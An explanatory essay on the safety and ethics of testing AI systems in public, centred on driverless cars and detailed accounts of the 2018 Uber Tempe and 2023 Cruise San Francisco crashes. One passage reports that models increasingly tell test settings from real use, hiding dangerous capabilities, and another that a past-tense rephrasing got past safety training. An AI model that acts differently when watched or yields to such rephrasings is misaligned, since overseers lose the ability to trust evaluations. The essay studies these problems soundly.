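# Why testing AI systems in public raises safety and ethical questions that laboratory testing does not

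## What changes when a test leaves the laboratory

Developers test an AI system many times before they release it, mostly in settings they control, such as computers, laboratories and closed tracks. Many systems then need a trial among the public. Driverless cars drive in ordinary traffic, delivery robots share the sidewalk with pedestrians, police forces point face-recognition cameras at shopping streets, and software agents act on websites that other people run. A *field test* is a trial of a system that nobody has yet shown to be safe or effective, in a place where it can affect bystanders. *Bystanders* are people who do not run the test or use the system, and who never agreed to take part.

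Engineers test an AI system in public so that it meets situations they did not script. A mistake that would only have delayed work in the laboratory can now injure a stranger. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental when people have too little operating experience with it to judge its benefits and risks. Simulations and laboratory work help, but much of the uncertainty goes away only once the technology is in use, so van de Poel treats its introduction as an experiment on society. Most of the detailed evidence about such experiments with AI concerns driverless cars, so it may not fully apply to chatbots or sidewalk robots.

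### From benchmark to general use

For a driverless car, testing usually runs through seven steps.

| Step | What happens | What it can reveal | Who can get hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The system works through a fixed set of questions or recordings | Whether it handles known cases, and how it compares with rivals | Nobody |
| Simulation | The software drives a virtual car through virtual traffic | Its behaviour in dangerous scenes, over thousands of variations | Nobody |
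| Closed track | A real car meets dummies and staged obstacles | How sensors, brakes and software work together | Test staff |
| Shadow mode | The system runs on live data while its outputs have no effect | What it would have decided in real traffic | Nobody through its decisions, though the car's human driver can still crash |
| Supervised field test | The system drives in traffic while a safety driver watches and takes over when necessary | How it copes with other road users, and they with it | Bystanders, passengers, the safety driver |
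| Unsupervised field test | The system drives with nobody at the wheel | Whether it copes when no one on board can rescue it | Bystanders and passengers |
| General use | The company runs the service for customers over a wide area | Rare faults and slow effects on a city | Anyone on or near the road |

The early stages of testing leave things out by design. A driving simulator contains only the road users its programmers included. A benchmark keeps its questions fixed so that scores stay comparable. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Reality Check* (2025) that this limits benchmarks to what they call first-order questions, such as how often a system gives the right answer. Finding out whether an AI assistant improves people's work requires watching them use it.

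Shadow mode tests a system in real traffic, seemingly at no risk, but it can't show how other drivers would react to the system's decisions. Suppose the system would have braked where the human driver carried on. Everything recorded after that moment follows from the human's decision, so nobody can tell whether the car behind would have stopped in time, because its driver never saw any brake lights.

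California has turned the later steps into legal requirements. According to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy commercially. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one. The manufacturer must also prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. Under those rules, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must make their case through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, then keep monitoring the cars after deployment.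 Regulators thus count road trials as part of the proof of safety, so the trials must take place before the proof is complete.

Engineers also go from road tests back to simulation. When a car does something odd in traffic, they can recreate the scene and run it again with the pedestrian a metre further to the left.

### The vocabulary of risk

A *hazard* is anything that can cause harm, such as a car that fails to detect a cyclist or a robot that blocks a wheelchair ramp. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be. *Exposure* is how many people encounter a situation in which the system could harm them, and how often. A public test changes exposure the most. The software may be identical on the track and on the street, but the number of people it could harm grows from a few employees to a whole neighbourhood.

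Companies limit exposure by setting an *operational design domain*, the conditions for which they designed the system. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the state's testing rules, lists the usual kinds of limit: geographic area, type of road, speed, weather, and time of day. Conditions can move outside these limits during a trip, for example when it starts to rain. The *automated driving system*, the hardware and software that does all the driving within the limits, may then have to bring the car to what the draft calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. How much a stop reduces that chance depends on where the car stops, and a railway crossing would be a dangerous place.

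Some hazards arise when something breaks, such as when a sensor fails or a cable comes loose. ISO 26262 is the international standard for these hazards. Its vocabulary, which the British standards body BSI publishes, expressly excludes how well a working system performs. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers much of what that leaves out. It concerns *functional insufficiency*, a failure in which nothing is broken but the design cannot handle the situation. The engineers may have specified the task incompletely, or the sensors and software may be working normally but not be good enough. An engineer can pull out a cable in the workshop and see what happens, but cannot stage a situation that nobody has thought of. Field tests are therefore most useful for functional insufficiencies.

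*Informed consent* is an agreement to take part that a person gives freely after learning the purpose and risks, and can withdraw. A passenger can give it before getting into a test car. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mutual Benefit* that no company could feasibly ask everyone its car might encounter on a public street, and ethicists disagree about what follows from that.

### A fault that appears once in 100,000 encounters

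An invented case shows how much work exposure does. Suppose a driverless car has a fault that appears, on average, once in 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian who is about to cross. Before the street trial its makers stage 500 such encounters on a closed track. The chance that they see the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^500 ≈ 0.005,

or about 0.5%. Out of 200 companies running this same track test on this same car, 199 would come away with a perfect record.

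The company then puts a fleet on the street that has 20,000 such encounters a day. With the same software, the expected number of faults is 20,000/100,000 = 0.2 a day, or about one every five days.

The clean track record was weak evidence of safety. By a standard rule of thumb, n independent trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/n. For 500 trials, that limit is one in 167, which is 600 times the true rate. To have a 95% chance of seeing this fault even once, the engineers would have to stage about 300,000 encounters, as many as the fleet has in fifteen days. A Californian test phase of 50,000 miles, at one such encounter per mile, would have a 39% chance of revealing the fault. Showing that a car is safer than a human driver takes far more driving than that.

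Whether anybody gets hurt depends on two further numbers. Say that a safety driver catches nine faults in ten, and that one in ten of the faults that slip through injures someone. The expected number of injuries per day is then

20,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002,

or one injury in 500 days. Without the safety driver it is one in 50 days. If the company also makes the fleet ten times larger, it is one in five days, and still nobody has touched the software.

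This arithmetic assumes that encounters are independent and that the track offers the same mix of pedestrians as the street, and neither assumption holds very well. If the fault needs a combination that no one thought to stage, such as a child in a dinosaur costume at dusk, the engineers could test for years without finding it, though they could stage it within a morning once they suspected it. Faults also cluster, because the cars in a fleet typically run the same software. A street festival that confuses one car can confuse forty in the same hour, and an average of one fault every five days does not show this.

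### What a laboratory cannot reproduce

Companies could spare bystanders all of this by staying on the track, but they have a serious reason not to. Goedicke and colleagues regard road tests as irreplaceable, and they mention that a car from Google's self-driving project, now the company Waymo, once came across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom. An animator could easily add that scene to a simulator now, but probably no one would have thought to include it beforehand. Language models also face inputs that testers may not anticipate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people could get past a model's safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

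People also adapt to a system, or use it in ways its makers did not plan for. Pedestrians who learn that a driverless car always yields may step out more boldly, and the car then faces traffic unlike any recorded before it arrived.

Some of the best measurements of this human part come from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some consulted one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

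The difference arose in how users and chatbots exchanged information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the information. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but users often failed to pick it out from the wrong suggestions.

The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. The study's findings on how poorly other tests predict results with human users are likely to stay relevant longer. Bean and colleagues also scored the models on exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a score above 80% corresponded to a result below 20% among human users. They then had a language model play the patient, as a cheap substitute for real participants. The simulated patients did better than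 the real ones and predicted their results only weakly. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "proxy displacement" for the mistake evaluators make here, which is to treat a convenient score as a measure of something complicated without evidence that it is one.

Still, the study was not a field test, since the participants had volunteered and the illnesses were fictional. A study with volunteers can therefore reveal much of what goes wrong between people and machines before anyone tests a system on the public.

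Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, trace the gap between evaluation and real use to assumptions about users. Researchers can check some of these assumptions against records of conversations, but checking assumptions about what people do with the advice requires data on outcomes. In one healthcare trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed, the two kinds accounted for roughly equal shares of the gap. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation, that test scenarios lack realism, and proposes building them from collections of real use cases. That should help with problems that appear in a conversation, but it is harder to see how it would help when a patient reads sound advice and does not act on it. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly criticises benchmarks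 in general for yielding little evidence of how people take up AI tools, work around them or ignore them.

Connections to other systems are also hard to reproduce in a laboratory. A driverless taxi may depend on a phone network, maps, traffic signals and *remote assistance*, meaning staff elsewhere who advise or direct the vehicle without continuously driving it. Under the new California DMV rules, emergency officials can send a manufacturer an electronic order to clear an area, and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. It must also respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. A company can test each of these links separately in an office, but those tests don't show whether forty cars, a handful of remote staff and an overloaded phone network can meet the deadlines together during a real fire.

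Some systems behave differently when they are being tested. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and switched the engine to a low-pollution mode only during the test. Yeung and Li (2025), in *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, take the scandal as a warning that a technology test needs the same methodical care as a scientific one. Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but a similar problem can arise with AI models without anyone planning it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. In another case they describe, language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice.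 These models' benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so more testing of the same kind would not have exposed the difference.

### The risks of the test itself

These are reasons to test in public at some stage, but they do not make public testing safe. Yeung and Li stress that a live test can itself do damage, some of it invisible. A trial of face recognition, for example, can intrude on the privacy of thousands of people who never notice it. A company therefore has to assess the risk of the trial as well as the risk of the product. If it is developing a self-driving car, it has to ask whom the unfinished version might injure on the streets where it is tested, as well as whether the finished car will injure fewer people than human drivers do over years of use.

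A trial has to be judged separately from the product being tested. A car that may one day save thousands of lives can be dangerous in its third week of testing, and a mediocre design can be fairly safe to test at walking pace with an attentive safety driver. The trial also adds hazards, since safety drivers get bored and prototype parts fail. When engineers change the software overnight, the previous day's clean record is for a different version of the car. Safeguards also limit what testers can learn, because when a safety driver brakes early, nobody learns whether the car would have stopped by itself.

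Van de Poel lists sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment with a new technology. Among other things, experimenters should first try every other reasonable way of learning about the risks, contain those risks as far as they reasonably can, scale up gradually, and be able and willing to stop. Four questions cover most of these conditions and apply to both driverless taxis and chatbots.

A description of the people exposed to a public test includes how many there were, how often they were exposed, whether they knew about it, and whether some of them, such as children or wheelchair users, were less able to get out of the way.

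The people exposed to a public test might be protected by a safety driver, a low speed limit, a narrow operational design domain or a remote operator with a good connection. These count as safeguards only if they work when needed.

Yeung and Li want testers to state the test's purpose and measure of success in advance, and to separate functional performance from operational effectiveness. A camera system may match faces accurately, which is functional performance, but still not help the police find anyone they would otherwise have missed. If a simulation or a test on volunteers could have given the same answer, the testers exposed the public to risk unnecessarily.

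*Who can stop the test?* A safety driver can stop one car, and a company can ground its fleet. The California DMV can restrict a fleet's size, location and speed, or the weather in which it operates. A bystander can usually do none of this and may not know that a test is under way. Acting quickly matters as much as having the authority to act. In the invented example, a company that takes two weeks to ground its fleet should expect about three more faults during that time.

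## The death of a pedestrian in Uber's road tests, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The software had been driving for 19 minutes, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), Herzberg was the first pedestrian in the world to die in a collision with a self-driving car.

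The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, obtained the car's sensor data and video of both the road and the driver. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), therefore gives an unusually exact account of how a public test went wrong.

### The last six seconds

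The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she had walked about 10 feet into the road. The software tracked her from then on, but kept reclassifying her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
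| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm and plan for a gradual slowdown |

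The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to continue along the lane. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or about to travel along its lane.

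Even if the software had classified the pedestrian correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, and could predict that they would cross only if it kept tracking them as pedestrians. No sensor or component failed that night, so this was a functional insufficiency.

Uber could have foreseen that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people doing so, and the company had trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies, but it had not prepared its software for jaywalkers. Red bricks on the median next to the crash site also looked like a footpath, although signs there prohibited crossing.

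The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. By the 3/n rule of thumb, that many runs without a death can rule out only death rates above roughly one in 17,000 runs. The runs also offered few chances to discover this fault. The city counted only 66 pedestrians along 500 feet of the road one day in June 2018, and a musical event nearby had probably raised the number.

### How much room the car had

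At 45 mph a car covers 66 feet per second. If it holds that speed, it travels 370 feet in 5.6 seconds and 79 feet in 1.2 seconds. (The NTSB puts Herzberg about 350 feet ahead at first detection, as the car was going slightly slower.) The distance it needs to stop is

braking distance = v²/(2a),

where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. Tempe police determined that this car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on this road, meaning 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity. That gives a braking distance of about 74 feet, assuming that the brakes work fully from the first instant and nobody needs time to react.

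When the radar detected Herzberg, the car had five times the distance it needed to stop. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it had only five feet more than it needed, which it would cover in less than a tenth of a second.

Uber's engineers had capped the software's braking at about 0.71 g, which lengthened the braking distance to 95 feet. They had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so reaching 0.71 g took 1.4 seconds, longer than the time remaining before the collision.

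Uber had worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it built in a delay called action suppression. If a situation demanded braking beyond the software's limits, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the safety driver had a chance to take over. It did not alert the driver when that second began. In Tempe, the software withheld braking while the car covered 66 of the last 79 feet before impact.

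After the pause, the software was designed to brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, although hard braking can save a life even when it comes too late to prevent the impact. By the same calculation, braking at 0.92 g from one second before impact would have cut the car's speed from 45 mph to about 14 mph. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

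### The safeguards around the software

The NTSB expects a system under development to fail, so it did not criticise Uber for testing software that made mistakes. It holds that the danger to the public depends on the safeguards around the system. Uber had removed some of these safeguards and never set up others.

The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars shared frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car's emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, without any help from the driver.

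Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo also either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. Uber solved the technical conflict within nine months of the crash by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority, and it could presumably have done so earlier.

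Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and left one person to do both jobs, which allowed it to run more cars. Some employees told Wired they had heard that the purpose was to spread labour costs over more miles, but Uber denies that cost played a part. The change removed a second person who could notice hazards and gave the remaining driver a reason to look away from the road. It also left no colleague in the car to see how the driver behaved. Two drivers whom Uber fired for taking photographs at work told Wired they would not have done it with someone else in the car.

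Uber filmed its drivers but seldom looked at the recordings. Managers said they made random checks, though they could not document how often. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones, retrained nine and fired the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

On her last trip, the safety driver looked down toward the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the stretch of road where Herzberg later died. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime when a driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Such a system could have alerted both the driver and a supervisor about 23 minutes before the crash.

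Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people, but none of them worked solely on assessing the risks of its road tests. The head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management. The unit had no formal safety plan. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* quotes one of the corporate values that staff were supposed to follow instead: "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter."

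Arizona's oversight did not make up for what Uber lacked. Governor Doug Ducey had opened the state's roads to self-driving tests by executive order in 2015, without asking companies to apply. IEEE Spectrum reports that the state's oversight committee met only twice and that officials collected no safety information from the companies. One committee member told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws slowed innovation and did little for safety. California, by contrast, required a permit. When Uber refused to apply for one in December 2016, the state revoked the test cars' registrations, and the next day Uber sent the cars to Arizona by truck.

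### What Uber could have learned earlier

Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind and eight times along the side. In two more, pedestrians vandalised a stopped test car. The test car struck something in only two incidents. Once it hit a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane, and once the safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

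This list pointed to risks that a manager could have missed by looking only for injured pedestrians or crashes that were Uber's fault. The twenty-five rear-end collisions may have happened because the test cars braked when the drivers behind did not expect it. The NTSB does not give the causes, but this would help to explain Uber's concern about false alarms. If so, suppressing the braking reduced the risk to the car behind but increased the risk to a pedestrian in front. The incident with the oncoming vehicle showed how much depended on an alert safety driver.

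Uber also received a direct warning on March 13, five days before the crash, when Robbie Miller, an operations manager in its self-driving truck programme, emailed executives and lawyers about the cars. According to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*, Miller wrote that a car had suffered damage nearly every other day in February and that the fleet should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles". One car had driven along a sidewalk for several metres, and another avoided a crash only because a neighbouring vehicle swerved. Reports of such events went unreviewed for days or weeks.

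The email implies far more incidents than the 37 the NTSB counted over a year and a half, but the NTSB included only those in autonomous mode, whereas Miller blamed the drivers' behaviour as well as the technology. Miller was working for a rival's start-up by the time the email became public, but he wrote it before the crash, so his later job is little reason to doubt it.

Miller recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85%, stopping tests after every accident and reviewing every incident immediately. Wired reports that he also recommended putting a second person back in each car. A smaller fleet would have immediately reduced the public's exposure to the test cars, but Uber was pushing for more driving. Former employees recall managers telling them to "crush miles", and by late 2017 the company was boasting of 84,000 miles a week.

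### Why safety drivers stop watching

People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. The NTSB uses the term *automation complacency* for supervising an automated system less closely than the task requires. It cites experiments with simulated industrial plants, studies of air traffic controllers, and its own investigation of a passenger ship that ran aground in 1995. This research also found that people detect failures less reliably when failures are rare, which is a particular problem for road tests.

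The driver learns to look away because brief glances at the phone have no consequences, and after enough uneventful trips longer glances feel safe too. Vasquez was on her 73rd trip around the route. During her 39 minutes on the road that night, the car had prompted her to take over once, for a few seconds, about 19 minutes before the crash.

The effect makes it harder to estimate how much protection a safety driver provides. In the earlier invented example, the driver caught nine faults in ten, however often they occurred. Suppose the engineers make faults ten times rarer, and the driver, with less to do, begins to miss half of them instead of a tenth. The number of faults the driver misses then falls by only half, rather than the 90% that engineers would have expected if they assumed a constant level of attention.

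In *Death By Uber 4*, the expert witness Marc Green cites a 2017 study by Large, Burnett and colleagues in which people supervising automated cars spent more time on other activities as they came to trust the automation. Participants in such research know they are being observed, and their sessions tend to be short. Green expects drivers who supervise a car for hours or days on end to perform much worse, which seems likely.

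People supervising self-driving cars have also stopped watching the road in actual tests. Wired reports that in 2013 Google let employees try its self-driving cars on their commute and told them to watch the road. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, and Google ended the experiment within weeks. Adam Caplinger, a safety driver for Uber in Pittsburgh, took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone in the car and reported himself. His managers then showed him a recording in which he went on typing while the car drove, which he did not remember doing. A company cannot rely on drivers to report lapses they do not notice.

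The evidence shows that telling safety drivers to pay attention is a weak safeguard, though it doesn't prove that every driver will fail. Uber employed 254 of them in Tempe and caught 18 breaking the phone rule across its programme, but it checked too few recordings to give a good estimate of how common the problem was. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, monitored attention in real time, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Previously, drivers could spend up to ten hours driving.

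Uber also tested at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Under its revised braking limits, a car at that speed needs about 36 feet to stop at 0.71 g. It covers 44 feet in 1.2 seconds, so with a warning as late as the one in Tempe, the car could have stopped in time even if the safety driver was looking at a phone.

### The dispute over the probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did were also contributing factors. Herzberg's blood contained methamphetamine at a level the NTSB considered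 a strong sign of impairment.

Green agrees with nearly all of the NTSB's analysis but rejects its conclusion. If inattention is the normal result of watching a reliable machine, Uber created the conditions for it and had months to correct them, while Vasquez had only seconds to react. Green suspects investigators tend to attribute an accident to the last person who could have prevented it. Even by that standard, singling out Vasquez looks inconsistent, because Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure were just as close to the collision.

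The NTSB could reply that it concentrated on the safeguards because software under development is expected to fail. But its own evidence suggests that a test should plan for human inattention too. Vasquez, however, did more than let her mind wander. Her account streamed a television show throughout the trip, which broke a rule she had learned in training. Her lawyers maintained that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on another phone. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. Green thinks the important question is why she felt safe looking away at all, which her choice of screen does not explain.

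Green's argument is weaker on what an attentive driver could have done. Green holds that very few people supervising such a car would have avoided Herzberg, given her dark clothes and the unexpected place, and concludes that looking away "had no effect on the outcome". The NTSB calculated that a driver coming out of the bend before the crash site would have had her in view from 243 feet away and could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. The 1.9-second limit looks cautious, since subtracting 74 feet for braking leaves 169 feet, or about 2.6 seconds at 45 mph.

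It is harder to determine how early a driver would have noticed Herzberg. She appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited at night found that people could see considerably better than the recording suggests. A police officer spotted a stand-in from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at only 5 mph in a staged exercise. An ordinary driver might well have hit Herzberg, but one who was watching the road would have had a chance to brake before impact, and even one second of full braking would have made the collision far less severe.

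Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, supported the findings but added a statement that also accused the company of complacency. He wrote that Uber had removed the second person because everything was going so well.

The courts dealt only with the driver. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within days, avoiding a possible legal precedent on liability, according to Fortune (2018). In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", KQED reported. According to Fortune (2019), the prosecutor also told police to investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the court, according to LAist's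 *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. However, Uber had also given her the second employee's work.

### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It made six recommendations in November 2019 and wrote to the recipients the following month, asking them to respond within 90 days (NTSB, 2019).

The National Transportation Safety Board asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, a company-wide method for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Uber had already begun and expected the work to take four to five years.

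The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, require a safety self-assessment from every company testing an automated driving system on public roads. It also recommended that NHTSA evaluate whether each company's plan includes appropriate safeguards, including adequate monitoring of the safety driver. Self-assessments were voluntary at the time. Sixteen companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone, and NHTSA had published no evaluation of them.

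The NTSB asked Arizona to require developers to apply for a permit before testing. Each application would include a plan for managing the risk of crashes and of inattentive drivers, and a group of experts would examine it before the state granted the permit. The NTSB also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials, to urge other states to do the same. In June 2019, 21 of those states had no rules on such tests. Arizona had suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death but had not changed its rules, so when the NTSB finished its investigation, any other company could still test there the way Uber had.

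## Cruise's driverless taxi and the injured pedestrian, 2023

California required permits that Arizona did not, and Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, held all of them. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of one of Cruise's driverless taxis. The taxi also hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

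Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to reconstruct the crash. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a regulatory filing, with many technical passages blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the reports' timelines and drew safety lessons, which neither firm had been hired to do. He recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. Their admissions against Cruise are therefore more believable than the rest.

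The taxi was legally past the testing stage because it ran under a deployment permit. But Cruise also held a permit for driverless testing, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later treated the crash as evidence about the test cars too. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, describes the technology as still in development.

### Complaints before the crash

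By the summer of 2023, San Francisco's emergency crews had made dozens of complaints about driverless taxis that blocked roads or got in the way at emergencies. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger transport, still allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand their paid services. A week later, a Cruise taxi went through a green light and collided with a fire truck that had its lights and siren on, injuring the taxi's passenger. The California Department of Motor Vehicles told Cruise to halve its fleet, but Cruise kept planning to launch in Los Angeles and other cities.

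The fire department and the city's transport agency had to work around stalled taxis but could not restrict the service, because only the state had that authority. Their complaints may have affected the crash in October. Koopman suspects that Cruise programmed its cars to leave the traffic lane quickly after a collision because the company had been criticized so much for blocking streets. The published parts of Exponent's report neither confirm nor rule this out. If he is right, Cruise made a rare danger more likely in order to reduce a frequent nuisance, much as Uber did when it suppressed emergency braking.

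### Before the impact

The taxi and the Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event | Taxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane for the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
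| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
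| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff connect to the taxi | Moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest with a wheel on her legs | 0 |

The taxi sped up the whole time the pedestrian was in its lane because its software predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. California's vehicle code tells drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action the pedestrian's safety requires. Koopman thinks the taxi may have broken this rule. Cruise might dispute this by citing the words "any other action", but speeding up left the taxi less time and distance to react.

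At the speeds in the table, the taxi covered about 111 feet between the time the pedestrian left its lane and the time she landed in front of it. If it had stayed at 13.5 mph, it would have covered about 90 feet and been some 43 feet from her instead of 21.5. Braking from that speed at a moderate 0.5 g takes about 12 feet, so the software would have had about a second and a half to react. On the night, it took about half a second. This assumes that everyone else would have moved in the same way, but it suggests that a little caution at the crosswalk would have prevented the second collision.

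The software had tracked the pedestrian for 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. By 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether either of them would cross the taxi's path, not whether they might hit each other. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the software's tracking of her became intermittent, and it never regained a stable track. Like Uber's software in Tempe, it lost information about a person when it needed that information to predict her path.

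As a fallback, Cruise had programmed its software to treat an unidentified object as a possible pedestrian, so the software braked hard when it detected something in the road ahead.

Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the pedestrian if the software had commanded braking when she landed in its lane. This is a very demanding standard because it leaves no time to recognise her. But the taxi had an earlier warning when the Nissan hit her. It was then about 77 feet from the point where it would hit her, and at 17.6 mph it could have stopped in about 21 feet by braking at 0.5 g. Exponent still concludes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. This is hard to reconcile with its own figures, and redactions hide much of the supporting analysis. Cruise went further when it announced the findings, writing that its car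 "unavoidably struck her".

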